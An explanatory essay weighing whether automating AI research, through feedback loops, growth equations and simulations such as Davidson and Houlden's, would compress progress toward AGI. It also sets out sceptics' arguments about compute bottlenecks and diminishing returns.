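# Would automating AI research quickly shorten the path to AGI?

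## What the question asks and the arithmetic of the feedback loop

Automating AI research means using AI systems to build better AI systems. At the leading companies, AI agents now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI.

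More capable AI can do more research, which in turn produces more capable AI. People disagree about how strong this feedback loop is, and so about whether it would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) much sooner than ordinary progress would. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do.

### Two questions that get merged

One question is whether partial automation, in which AI does some of the research and people do the rest, makes capabilities advance faster, and by how much. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, includes a test for this. The company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when capabilities advance twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI, rather than extra chips, is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research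 right now*, concludes from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic has already reached this threshold. Anthropic had said only that it might do so imminently.

The other question is how fast progress would be once AI can do all of AI research, and whether it would keep getting faster. Even if the answer to the first question is yes, progress might not keep accelerating. A laboratory could double its pace with AI assistants and still find, after full automation, that each further gain takes longer than the last.

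The second question also bears only indirectly on the date of AGI. AI research is cognitive work, so an AGI can do it by definition. If the first system able to automate all of AI research is already an AGI, faster progress afterwards can't bring AGI sooner, though it affects when something far beyond human ability arrives. Full automation shortens the path to AGI only if an automated AI researcher comes first, with other abilities still missing. Experts disagree about how far such a system would be from AGI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where some participants found it self-evident that AI good at AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected every new field to need its own costly data collection.

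### What a laboratory does, and with what

AI laboratories develop a new model by testing many small changes. A researcher proposes a change, perhaps to the network's architecture, the filtering of its training data or the training procedure. An engineer, or increasingly an AI agent, writes the code. The laboratory then trains small models with and without the change, and someone judges whether the gain is real and would hold at larger scale. The changes that pass go into a final training run, which produces the model that customers use.

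Toner and colleagues arrange this work as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, then generating ideas, then strategy and leadership. AI helps most near the bottom. Owen and Bye still found an obvious gap in AI's ability to carry out research projects from start to finish in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026).

AI progress comes from more computing power or better software, which here includes algorithms, data and training methods. Software progress is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the same result needs half the training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as an illustration. The training time needed to match it fell about 700-fold by 2026, which is between nine and ten doublings in seven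 years. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

Those gains depend on five inputs. Research labour is the thinking and coding, whether people or AI do it. Experiment compute is used to test ideas, inference compute to run AI researchers, and training compute for the final run. All of the training also needs data. Cunningham and colleagues collect the little that outsiders know about the proportions. Final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments took most of the rest. By another estimate from that year, researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing a model. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the budget goes to inference for research, although it may be the input that is changing fastest. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal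 coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Good's argument and the step it skips

The idea that this loop might run away dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'."

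The premises establish only that the machine can design a better successor. They leave open how much better the successor is, how long the work takes, and whether the next improvement is harder to find than the last. If designing a successor gets harder faster than the machines get smarter, each machine can still build a better one, as Good described, while progress slows down. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection, that diminishing returns or a bottleneck somewhere in the loop can prevent the explosion.

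Later writers named the missing link. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham (2026) quotes him in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of the vocabulary since Good. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, discussed the same link as the returns on reinvesting cognitive work. Even proportionality may not be enough, because if "capacity to design" means the amount of useful research a system can do, that amount can grow in proportion to intelligence while the difficulty of research grows faster.

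### Recursive self-improvement and self-sustaining acceleration

The loop is popularly called "recursive self-improvement", a name that causes a good deal of confusion. Yudkowsky used it for a "seed AI" that understands and modifies itself, but few people now mean that. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls this the hard version, in which an AI rewrites its own workings and keeps its memories and goals. In the easy version, AIs take over from human researchers and build other, better AIs. Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of the idea, asks in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) what the "self" in the phrase refers to. In the easy version, it is a company's research programme, in which each model helps to make a different one.

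People also disagree about how much feedback "recursive self-improvement" requires. METR researchers sorted recent uses and found that some writers apply the term to any feedback from models to better models, others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to full autonomy. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, like AISI, reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people. Clark has elsewhere also accepted a "prosaic" sense, a compounding speed-up in the laboratories' productivity, alongside this "maximalist" one. Recursive self-improvement has been going on for years under the loosest definition but has not begun under the strictest.

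Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the term aside and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up through AI's own contribution while human labour and compute stay fixed. Full automation does not guarantee this, because new ideas can become harder to find faster than the AIs improve. Acceleration can also sustain itself before full automation if AI does enough of the work. When it is driven only by better algorithms and data, with no additional chips, it is usually called a software intelligence explosion.

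### The growth equation

Economists have long used a simple equation for how technology grows, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R research effort. Then

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more research goes on at once. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. Below 1, researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A makes its role easier to see:

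growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

If β is zero, a given effort always produces the same percentage gain, but if β is positive, that gain shrinks with every improvement made. In that case, if all the researchers are human, growth slows unless the laboratory keeps hiring, because R does not depend on A. In the long run, each doubling of research effort produces λ/β doublings of efficiency, a ratio called the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress has needed ever more researchers in fields from farming to semiconductors.

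Now let AI do the research on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality, so AI labour grows in proportion to A. (This assumes that running models gets cheaper about as fast as training them does. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, judges that both kinds of efficiency double roughly every six months.) If labour is all that research needs, R can be replaced by A:

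growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A when λ/β exceeds 1, which is the condition missing from Good's argument.

Research also needs experiments, however, and the chips for those are fixed. A common way to include them is to write research effort as R = L^α × E^(1−α), where L is labour and E is experiment compute. Here α (alpha) is labour's share: 1% more labour yields α% more research effort. With E fixed and L growing in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(αλ−β), and acceleration sustains itself only if

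αλ/β > 1

The share α can in principle be observed, because Cunningham and colleagues show that it equals the fraction of the research budget that goes to labour if a laboratory spends its money efficiently. They write the general condition as a product of three responses, which measure how strongly algorithms respond to research effort, research effort to AI capabilities, and capabilities to better algorithms. In the simpler version above, α stands in for the last two. By their rough calibration, the product is below 1 for now but appears to be rising.

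### A worked example

Suppose that λ = 1 and β = 0.5, which makes the returns to research 2, and that the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency after full automation takes 12 months. These round numbers are illustrative, and the true returns are disputed.

If labour is the only input (α = 1), the growth rate is proportional to the square root of A. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by about 1.41 and shortens the next doubling by the same factor. The second doubling takes about 8.5 months, the third 6, and the fourth a little over 4. These times form an infinite geometric series that sums to 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months.

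If labour's share is 0.4, the exponent αλ − β is −0.1. Each doubling then takes about 7% longer than the one before, so the first takes 12 months, the second 12.9 and the third 13.8. Progress slows even though AI still does all the research labour and keeps getting better. The table adds two intermediate cases. Ten doublings are slightly more than the 700-fold gain since GPT-2.

| Labour's share α | αλ/β | Each doubling, against the last | Time for ten doublings |
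|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 29% shorter | 40 months |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 90 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | same length | 120 months |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 167 months |

An infinite number of doublings in 41 months is impossible. The equation allows only about 16 days for the tenth doubling, which is little time to train anything. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* attributes this problem to treating improvement as continuous when each generation of AI takes some physical time to produce. Faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once that time could not shrink any further. The top row is therefore best read as a description of the early doublings.

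The table also suggests that the change at the threshold of 1 is less abrupt than the phrase "intelligence explosion" implies. The cases at 0.6 and 0.4 lie on opposite sides of the threshold, but over ten doublings they differ by a factor of less than two.

The length of the first doubling can matter more, because every figure in the last column scales with it. It depends on how much research speeds up when automation becomes complete. Forethought treats this jump separately from any later acceleration, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) likewise gives the initial speed-up its own parameter, alongside the returns and the distance to the limits of software. GovAI's paper compares the thousands of people working on frontier AI research today with the equivalent of millions after automation, roughly a thousandfold increase in labour.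 With α = 0.4 and λ = 1, that increase makes research about 16 times as fast. If efficiency doubled every 12 months before the jump, the next doubling takes a little over three weeks, and ten doublings take under 11 months, even though each takes longer than the last. Years of progress could therefore fit into months without any self-sustaining acceleration.

That calculation depends heavily on α staying at 0.4 while labour grows a thousandfold. If extra researchers cannot make up for scarce experiments, α falls as labour becomes plentiful, and most of the jump disappears.

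The same arithmetic applies to partial automation. Suppose AI tools make researchers four times as productive. With α = 0.4, research effort rises by a factor of 4^0.4, and algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast. The overall speed-up in capabilities is smaller, because part of the progress comes from adding chips, which the tools do not supply. Unless the tools keep getting better or the laboratory keeps adding people and compute, β gradually eliminates the gain.

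Participants in the Georgetown workshop often talked past each other because they had different mental models of automation. Toner and colleagues sketch four, which differ mostly in these few numbers. In the "explosion" model, AI takes over one task after another and αλ/β stays above 1. In the "fizzle" model, automation proceeds just as far, but β is too high for the gains to compound. The third model is named after Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that when one part of a process is sped up, the remaining parts limit the overall speed. In this model, α is small, or becomes small, because research is still limited by people or machines that AI cannot replace. In the "expanding pie" model, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so AI labour never grows in full proportion to A.

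## The case that automated research would compress years of progress

The most detailed version of this case comes from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. He and Daniel Eth argued in Forethought's 2025 paper that once AI does all AI research, progress could keep accelerating even if the stock of chips stayed fixed. He and Thomas Houlden then simulated how fast and how far progress might go. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects faster acceleration than they do. Eth and Davidson were also among the 22 authors who restated the case in GovAI's September 2026 paper, along with the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. The group calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but thinks it suggests that an intelligence explosion is possible.

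### Copies and speed

Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the same chips can run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that for a frontier model of early 2025, the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, with each copy producing about ten words a second. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. If one copy can do the work of a good AI researcher, so can all the others, and they can run day and night.

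GovAI reaches a similar figure using a different method. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though GovAI allows that the number could be ten times higher or lower.

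That estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert needs about as much computation to run as today's models, which may be too optimistic. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the first automated researchers need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect that stage to be short because further software gains would reduce the computation each automated researcher needs.

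Making researchers faster speeds up progress more than adding researchers does, because additional researchers duplicate some of each other's work. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, 30 times as many researchers make software progress 2.8 times as fast. Making each researcher think 30 times faster makes it 5.5 times as fast, and doing both makes it about 15 times as fast.

The formula applies the same discount at every scale, so doubling the number of copies raises the pace by the same percentage however many there already are. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, disputes this, arguing that extra researchers help only if there are enough separate, useful tasks to do at once. Its author still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but does not base that view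 on the usual evidence.

### Why each gain could speed up the next

A large workforce would make progress faster, but the stronger claim is that progress would then keep accelerating. Toby Ord recounts an early version of this argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the researchers would then run twice as fast and finish the next in one year, the one after in six months, and so on, until speed became infinite after four years. In practice, each step would need a new generation of chips, which takes years to design and manufacture. With software, a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately.

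Software gains may still get harder to find, and Eth and Davidson use an imaginary laboratory to show that progress could then either slow down or speed up. The laboratory starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take two months, three months and four and a half months, and progress slows. But if each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, they take two months, one and a half, and a little over one. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

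In this example the AI researchers become more numerous but never smarter. Ord points out that recent economic models of the feedback loop often share this feature. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

The returns to research determine which of the two laboratories is more realistic. Epoch AI estimated returns of 1.4 for image recognition, with an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 2.4, by comparing gains in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Its central estimates in four other areas of computing ran from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson estimated about 0.5 to 2 for AI research on fixed hardware. They warn that the formula itself may be wrong, since much of the support for it comes from other technologies, and that this could overturn their analysis.

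*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives newer estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three fields the 90% range extends below 1. Ho and Whitfill also consider the available measures of research effort and its results very imperfect.

GovAI turns these central values into a timetable. It assumes that the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes 4.5 months, about the recent rate, and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today. The calculation leaves out shortages of data or experiment compute. It also sets λ, the exponent on research effort, at 1.4, so doubling research effort more than doubles progress. Davidson and Houlden assume 0.6, and with that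 value and the same returns, the tenfold acceleration takes about three years. On the other hand, GovAI's timetable starts from today's pace, so it omits the initial jump from millions of new researchers.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden include that jump. Their simulation begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times faster, which multiplies research labour by 900. After that, compute stays fixed and labour grows in proportion to software quality. They ran the growth equation many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from the ranges below.

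| Input | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Researchers' opinions and a simple formula |
| Returns to research, including labour's share (αλ/β) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | One measurement and several adjustments |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | Judgement |

A fourth input, for how much extra parallel labour raises the pace, affects only how quickly progress speeds up or slows down.

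Estimates of the initial speed-up rest mostly on what AI researchers expect. Five researchers estimated that overall AI progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5, which corresponds to about 10 times for software alone. Their estimates for separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs, combined to 28 times for software. The AI Futures Project asked researchers how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow them down, and the project's estimate implies a speed-up of 21 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements.

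Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's measured returns of 1.4 for image recognition. They double this to 2.8 because better training methods produce more capable AI researchers as well as ones that need less compute. They base this step on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. They raise the figure to 4 to account for techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute no longer grows, and to 1.7 because researchers can no longer pick up the easy gains that come with each larger scale of hardware. The second cut is based on two measurements of progress in image recognition, one of which holds capability constant and shows slower gains. Finally, they lower the figure to 1.2 to allow for returns to decline by 2030.

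Davidson and Houlden drew values evenly on a logarithmic scale from a third of that median to three times it, which put 58% of the draws above 1. Their estimate that progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate after the initial jump therefore follows from the range they chose.

The distance to the limits is the most speculative input, and they call its uncertainty "massive". They assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a person's learning over 30 years, and allow for a factor of 100 either way. They add another four to ten factors of ten because learning could be far more efficient than a human's, with better data and without the physical constraints of a brain. The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate, with effective compute growing about tenfold a year.

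### What the simulation found

In 57% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress fit into one year, and in 18% at least ten years do. For four months, the figures are 41% and 12%. Davidson and Houlden round the one-year results to 60% and 20%, and advise against taking more than one digit seriously.

These are years of total progress at the recent rate, and Davidson and Houlden assume that half of that progress came from software and half from additional compute. In the simulation, compute stands still, so software has to supply both halves. Three years of total progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. They assume that software had been doubling every three months, so that is 24 doublings. (This is faster than the usual rate for algorithmic efficiency because they count any improvement as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers.)

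Going from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took three years, and going from ChatGPT to OpenAI's o3 model took another three. If AGI is three years of ordinary progress beyond the first fully automated AI researcher, compressing those three years into one would bring AGI two years closer.

The AI Futures Project's median scenario is more aggressive. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate that there is about a 20% chance of progress faster than that scenario under their own model. Both researchers are more conservative than some earlier writers, such as Yudkowsky, who in 2013 thought an intelligence explosion might take anything from years to seconds. They do not expect 30 years of progress in one year without a major change in how AI works.

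Davidson and Houlden hold compute fixed, which probably makes their results too low, because companies would keep adding chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the feedback loop to other sectors. With full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, growth in its simple simulation becomes infinite within six years. But Davidson and Houlden also assume that people never slow the work down to understand the results, check their safety or assess legal risks.

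### Which input matters most

Whether three years of progress fit into one depends most on the returns to research. The table shows the initial speed-up that would fit 24 doublings into a year, calculated from Davidson and Houlden's formula with constant returns and the fourth input at its median.

| Returns, including labour's share | Required initial speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 45 times |
| 0.8 | 12 times |
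| 1 | 6 times |
| 1.2 | 4 times |
| 2 | 2.3 times |

With returns of 0.6, even an initial speed-up of 32, the top of the range, is too low, but with returns of 2, almost any value in the range is enough. The actual requirements are somewhat higher because returns in the simulation fall as software approaches its limits. Doubling the initial speed-up makes everything happen twice as fast. The distance to the limits matters most for the ten-year result, which requires room for software to improve by more than ten orders of magnitude and returns that stay high for most of that improvement.

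The most influential input is thus based on a measurement, but the result depends heavily on how that measurement is adjusted. If Davidson and Houlden had not doubled the returns to account for more capable researchers, their final estimate would have been about 0.6 instead of 1.2. The median would then be too low for three years of progress to be compressed into one. Their separate estimate for efficiency gains alone is 1 to 2, but it does not include the later cuts for fixed compute and declining returns.

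Davidson and Houlden also answer a technical objection that their simulation draws the returns and the fourth input independently, even though both depend on labour's share and on how well research can run in parallel. They reply that the historical evidence bears directly on the returns, which are the ratio of software growth to growth in research effort. If labour matters more than they thought, ideas must also be getting harder to find more quickly than they thought, or the ratio would not match the data.

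### Whether earlier systems will have taken the easy gains

A more serious objection, which Davidson and Houlden raise, is that full automation will arrive gradually. If full automation makes software progress 30 times as fast, weaker systems may already have made it ten times as fast and used up many of the easy improvements. Software would then start closer to its limits, with lower returns, than the simulation assumes, so the simulation's results would be too high.

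They reply with a second version of the simulation, which starts with today's AI and lets its contribution build up over five years. In this version, the chance of fitting three years of progress into one is 59%, about the same as before, but the chance of fitting ten years into one rises to 32%.

This is only a partial answer. The second version starts earlier, when more easy gains remain, so they raised the median returns to 1.7 and the median distance to the limits to 14 years. They think these more favourable inputs probably explain the bigger explosion. AI's contribution also builds up while compute grows about 4,000-fold, so this version no longer tests whether software alone is enough.

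The objection applies less strongly to the claim that automation would bring AGI sooner. If weaker systems find the easy improvements first, less progress remains for the period after full automation, but the earlier gains still bring AGI closer.

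## The case that research compute and other inputs would hold progress back

Davidson and Houlden based their simulation on the historical ratio of software gains to growth in the number of researchers. Sceptics object that laboratories also bought more chips and spent more money every year, so the history of algorithmic progress does not show what extra labour would achieve on its own.

Estimating research returns from staff growth alone can overstate them, by an amount that depends on labour's share of research effort, α. Suppose a laboratory doubles both its staff and its experiment compute every year, and its algorithmic efficiency doubles too. An estimate based only on staff gives returns of 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. But if α is 0.4, doubling staff without adding compute eventually yields only 0.4 of a doubling in efficiency, far below the threshold. When staff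 and compute always grow together, the data fit both estimates equally well.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make this argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They accept that if researchers' effort were the only input, Epoch AI's measurements would make a software intelligence explosion about as likely as not. But they doubt that labour alone could improve software by many orders of magnitude. Among the kinds of software Epoch AI had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest gains in efficiency, each about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, but concede that it doesn't show how far extra labour could replace them.

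That depends on the elasticity of substitution, for which Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate in AI research. (Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, later tried to estimate it from data on four laboratories.) They instead used economists' estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing. With that value, they calculate, an explosion would end before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Factories may be a poor guide to AI laboratories, and Erdil and Barnett call the evidence low-quality. They cannot rule out a value of 1 or more, which would make an explosion possible in principle, but they think it should be considered unlikely until someone shows otherwise.

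An episode at OpenAI fits the idea that chips are scarce. On 7 August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Growth in work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips, although any company that pays for chips will try to keep them busy.

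### Research as a small part of the economy

Erdil and Barnett mainly argue that AI that could do any job would add most of its value in ordinary work, rather than in research and development (R&D). Between 1988 and 2022, output per unit of labour in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. By their estimate, private and public R&D each contributed about 0.2 percentage points, or about a fifth of the growth together. Additional capital accounts for around half, and much of the rest comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of knowledge. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If AI did this ordinary work, the larger economy could reinvest the proceeds, and Erdil and Barnett think economic growth could eventually run at ten times today's rate or more.

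Erdil and Barnett's claim about economic value bears on the date of AGI because they also expect AI to automate research late. Of the 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks qualified. The others require handling samples, operating equipment, coordinating with people or keeping a long project on course. By the time AI can do all of that, they argue, it will already have taken over a large share of ordinary jobs. If they are right, full automation of research would not arrive well ahead of AGI, so it would come too late to shorten the path.

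Medical science is a poor stand-in for AI research, which involves no tissue samples. Agents already write most of the code at the leading AI companies, but the argument is stronger for long projects. In OpenAI's data for the first half of 2026, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

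Erdil and Barnett also expected AI companies to earn more by automating ordinary work than by building specialised reasoners for research. But OpenAI has made AI research its top priority, ahead of models that sell, according to a summary of remarks by its researcher Noam Brown that appears alongside Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

### Large gains in activity, small gains in research

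Naam is a futurist and novelist who forecast the fall in solar power prices long before most people expected it. In an essay published on 27 September 2026, he accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but doubts that even fully autonomous research would lead to runaway progress, because every step from AI activity to better AI has diminishing returns.

His most striking evidence, in the follow-up essay *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), comes from OpenAI. Token use per researcher there grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Since 124-fold growth is almost seven doublings, each doubling of tokens came with about 7% more experiments. The agents may account for only part of that increase, because OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly.

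Token counts exaggerate the growth in labour, however, because token use started from a low base. At the beginning of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of agents. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 days for every human workday. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, total labour would have risen about fourfold, and each doubling of labour would have come with about 26% more experiments. That still implies diminishing returns, but much milder ones. This comparison is rough because nobody knows what an agent's day is worth. The number of experiments is also an imperfect measure of research, because agents might improve experiments without running more of them.

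Naam also cites OpenAI's finding that its models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had suggested. This matters because the work that agents cannot do comes to take up most of the time. The economist Benjamin Jones models this effect in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025). In his model, how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for agent use.

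The essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of a process that is 95% automated, where taste, creativity or bureaucracy in the last 5% can still limit the overall speed. But if that 5% takes a twentieth of the original time, the process can still become up to 20 times as fast. Such bottlenecks would rule out a large acceleration only if the remaining work were well over 5%, or grew.

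Naam also argues that laboratories need exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace, since extra training and thinking time both have steeply diminishing returns. He cites a report from Anthropic that more powerful AI has been key to *maintaining* its current rate of progress. On his reading, better AI has mostly offset the growing difficulty of research. But the report suggests that progress would have slowed without AI, so a steady growth rate can hide a large contribution from AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the trend leads to full self-improvement only if it goes far enough and there is "enough compute".

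### A loop five to ten times too weak

Naam concludes from the available data that the software feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He calls this estimate tentative and says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

If Naam's factor is αλ/β, which has to exceed 1 in the growth equation, its value today is 0.1 to 0.2. Davidson and Houlden's range began at 0.4, so Naam's loop would be weaker than any they simulated.

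The result comes from multiplying and dividing three parameters, so moderate disagreements about each one can produce very different estimates. If labour's share and the gain from parallel work are each half as large as an optimist thinks, and ideas get harder to find twice as fast, the loop is eight times weaker. Equally moderate changes in the other direction would close the gap.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. Suppose that the chips for experiments and for running AI researchers both grow at a steady rate g. AI labour then grows at g plus the growth rate of A, and software progress settles at

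growth rate of A = λg / (β − αλ)

The first result column of the table compares this with a lab whose human workforce grows as fast as its chips. The second shows the eventual benefit of a one-off thousandfold increase in research labour, which is about what GovAI expects from full automation.

| Strength of the loop (αλ/β) | Long-run pace of software progress | Extra doublings of efficiency from 1,000 times the labour |
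|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 |
| 0.8 | 5 times | 40 |

If the strength of Naam's loop is between 0.1 and 0.2, even a thousandfold increase in labour puts software only one to two and a half doublings ahead of where it would otherwise have been. At the average pace since GPT-2, that is between ten months and two years of progress. At 0.5, which is also too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, the benefit is ten doublings, slightly more than all the gains since GPT-2. The full gain would take a long time to arrive, though, and the limits of software might cut it short. The benefit therefore depends heavily on whether the loop is too weak by a factor of ten or by a factor of two.

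The evidence does not settle this. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli also calibrated a model to recent AI progress and found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. In his model, better AI can take over more research tasks and can do more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already performs. The acceleration sustains itself only if both abilities improve fast enough. Tadepalli estimates that the first probably does, while the second is very close to the threshold. Uncertainty about the second accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other parameters combined. Since another calibration puts self-sustaining acceleration at about even odds, Naam's factor looks more precise than the data allow.

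It also describes today's loop, in which people still do much of the work. Naam replies that full autonomy would not eliminate diminishing returns. That is true, but the loop can get stronger as AI takes on more tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger.

### Whether millions of agents would help

Naam's follow-up, published on 19 October, addresses the argument from copies. He finds that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but helps much less with harder ones, and that the gains may level off. At 100 agents, the measured gains are already far smaller than models of an intelligence explosion assume, and at a billion agents the gap reaches several orders of magnitude.

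The figure for a billion agents is an extrapolation from experiments with far fewer. A laboratory would also spread its agents over many questions rather than put them all on one, so the speed that Naam concedes they have could still bring results sooner. In the same month, observers widely credited a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. This is a partial counterexample, but a mathematical proof needs few experiments, so it is weak evidence about research that has to wait for chips.

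### What the November measurements change

Naam saw no sign of acceleration in September. In November METR published its assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's progress had sped up in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the dispute, the economics writer Noah Smith, whose blog carried both of Naam's essays, points out that the finding relies on private data and Anthropic's internal capability index, so outsiders must take much of it on trust. Still, the finding contradicts Naam's premise for at least one leading company, and Naam's October follow-up came too early to respond to it.

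His argument about rising costs still holds. Smith also reports an analysis by economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They too conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

A faster pace also doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself, because a sudden increase in research labour raises the growth rate for a while even when the loop is weak. If the loop is as weak as Naam thinks, the acceleration at Anthropic should fade unless the company adds chips or people faster than before. If the pace holds or increases without that, his estimate of the loop's strength is too low.

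### Progress at the speed of investment

These writers all expect AI to keep improving. Naam predicts "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of nearly any other technology. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also expects a year or more of rapid gains at the frontier, but no fast takeoff. Erdil and Barnett think that more computing power, rather than cleverer research, will drive most of the progress, and that AI will take over jobs gradually over several years or even decades.

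The growth equation predicts that as long as the loop is below the threshold, the long-run pace of software progress is proportional to g, the growth rate of chips. If companies halve that growth rate, the pace of software progress eventually halves too. If they stop adding chips and people, software progress keeps slowing down, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration would continue.

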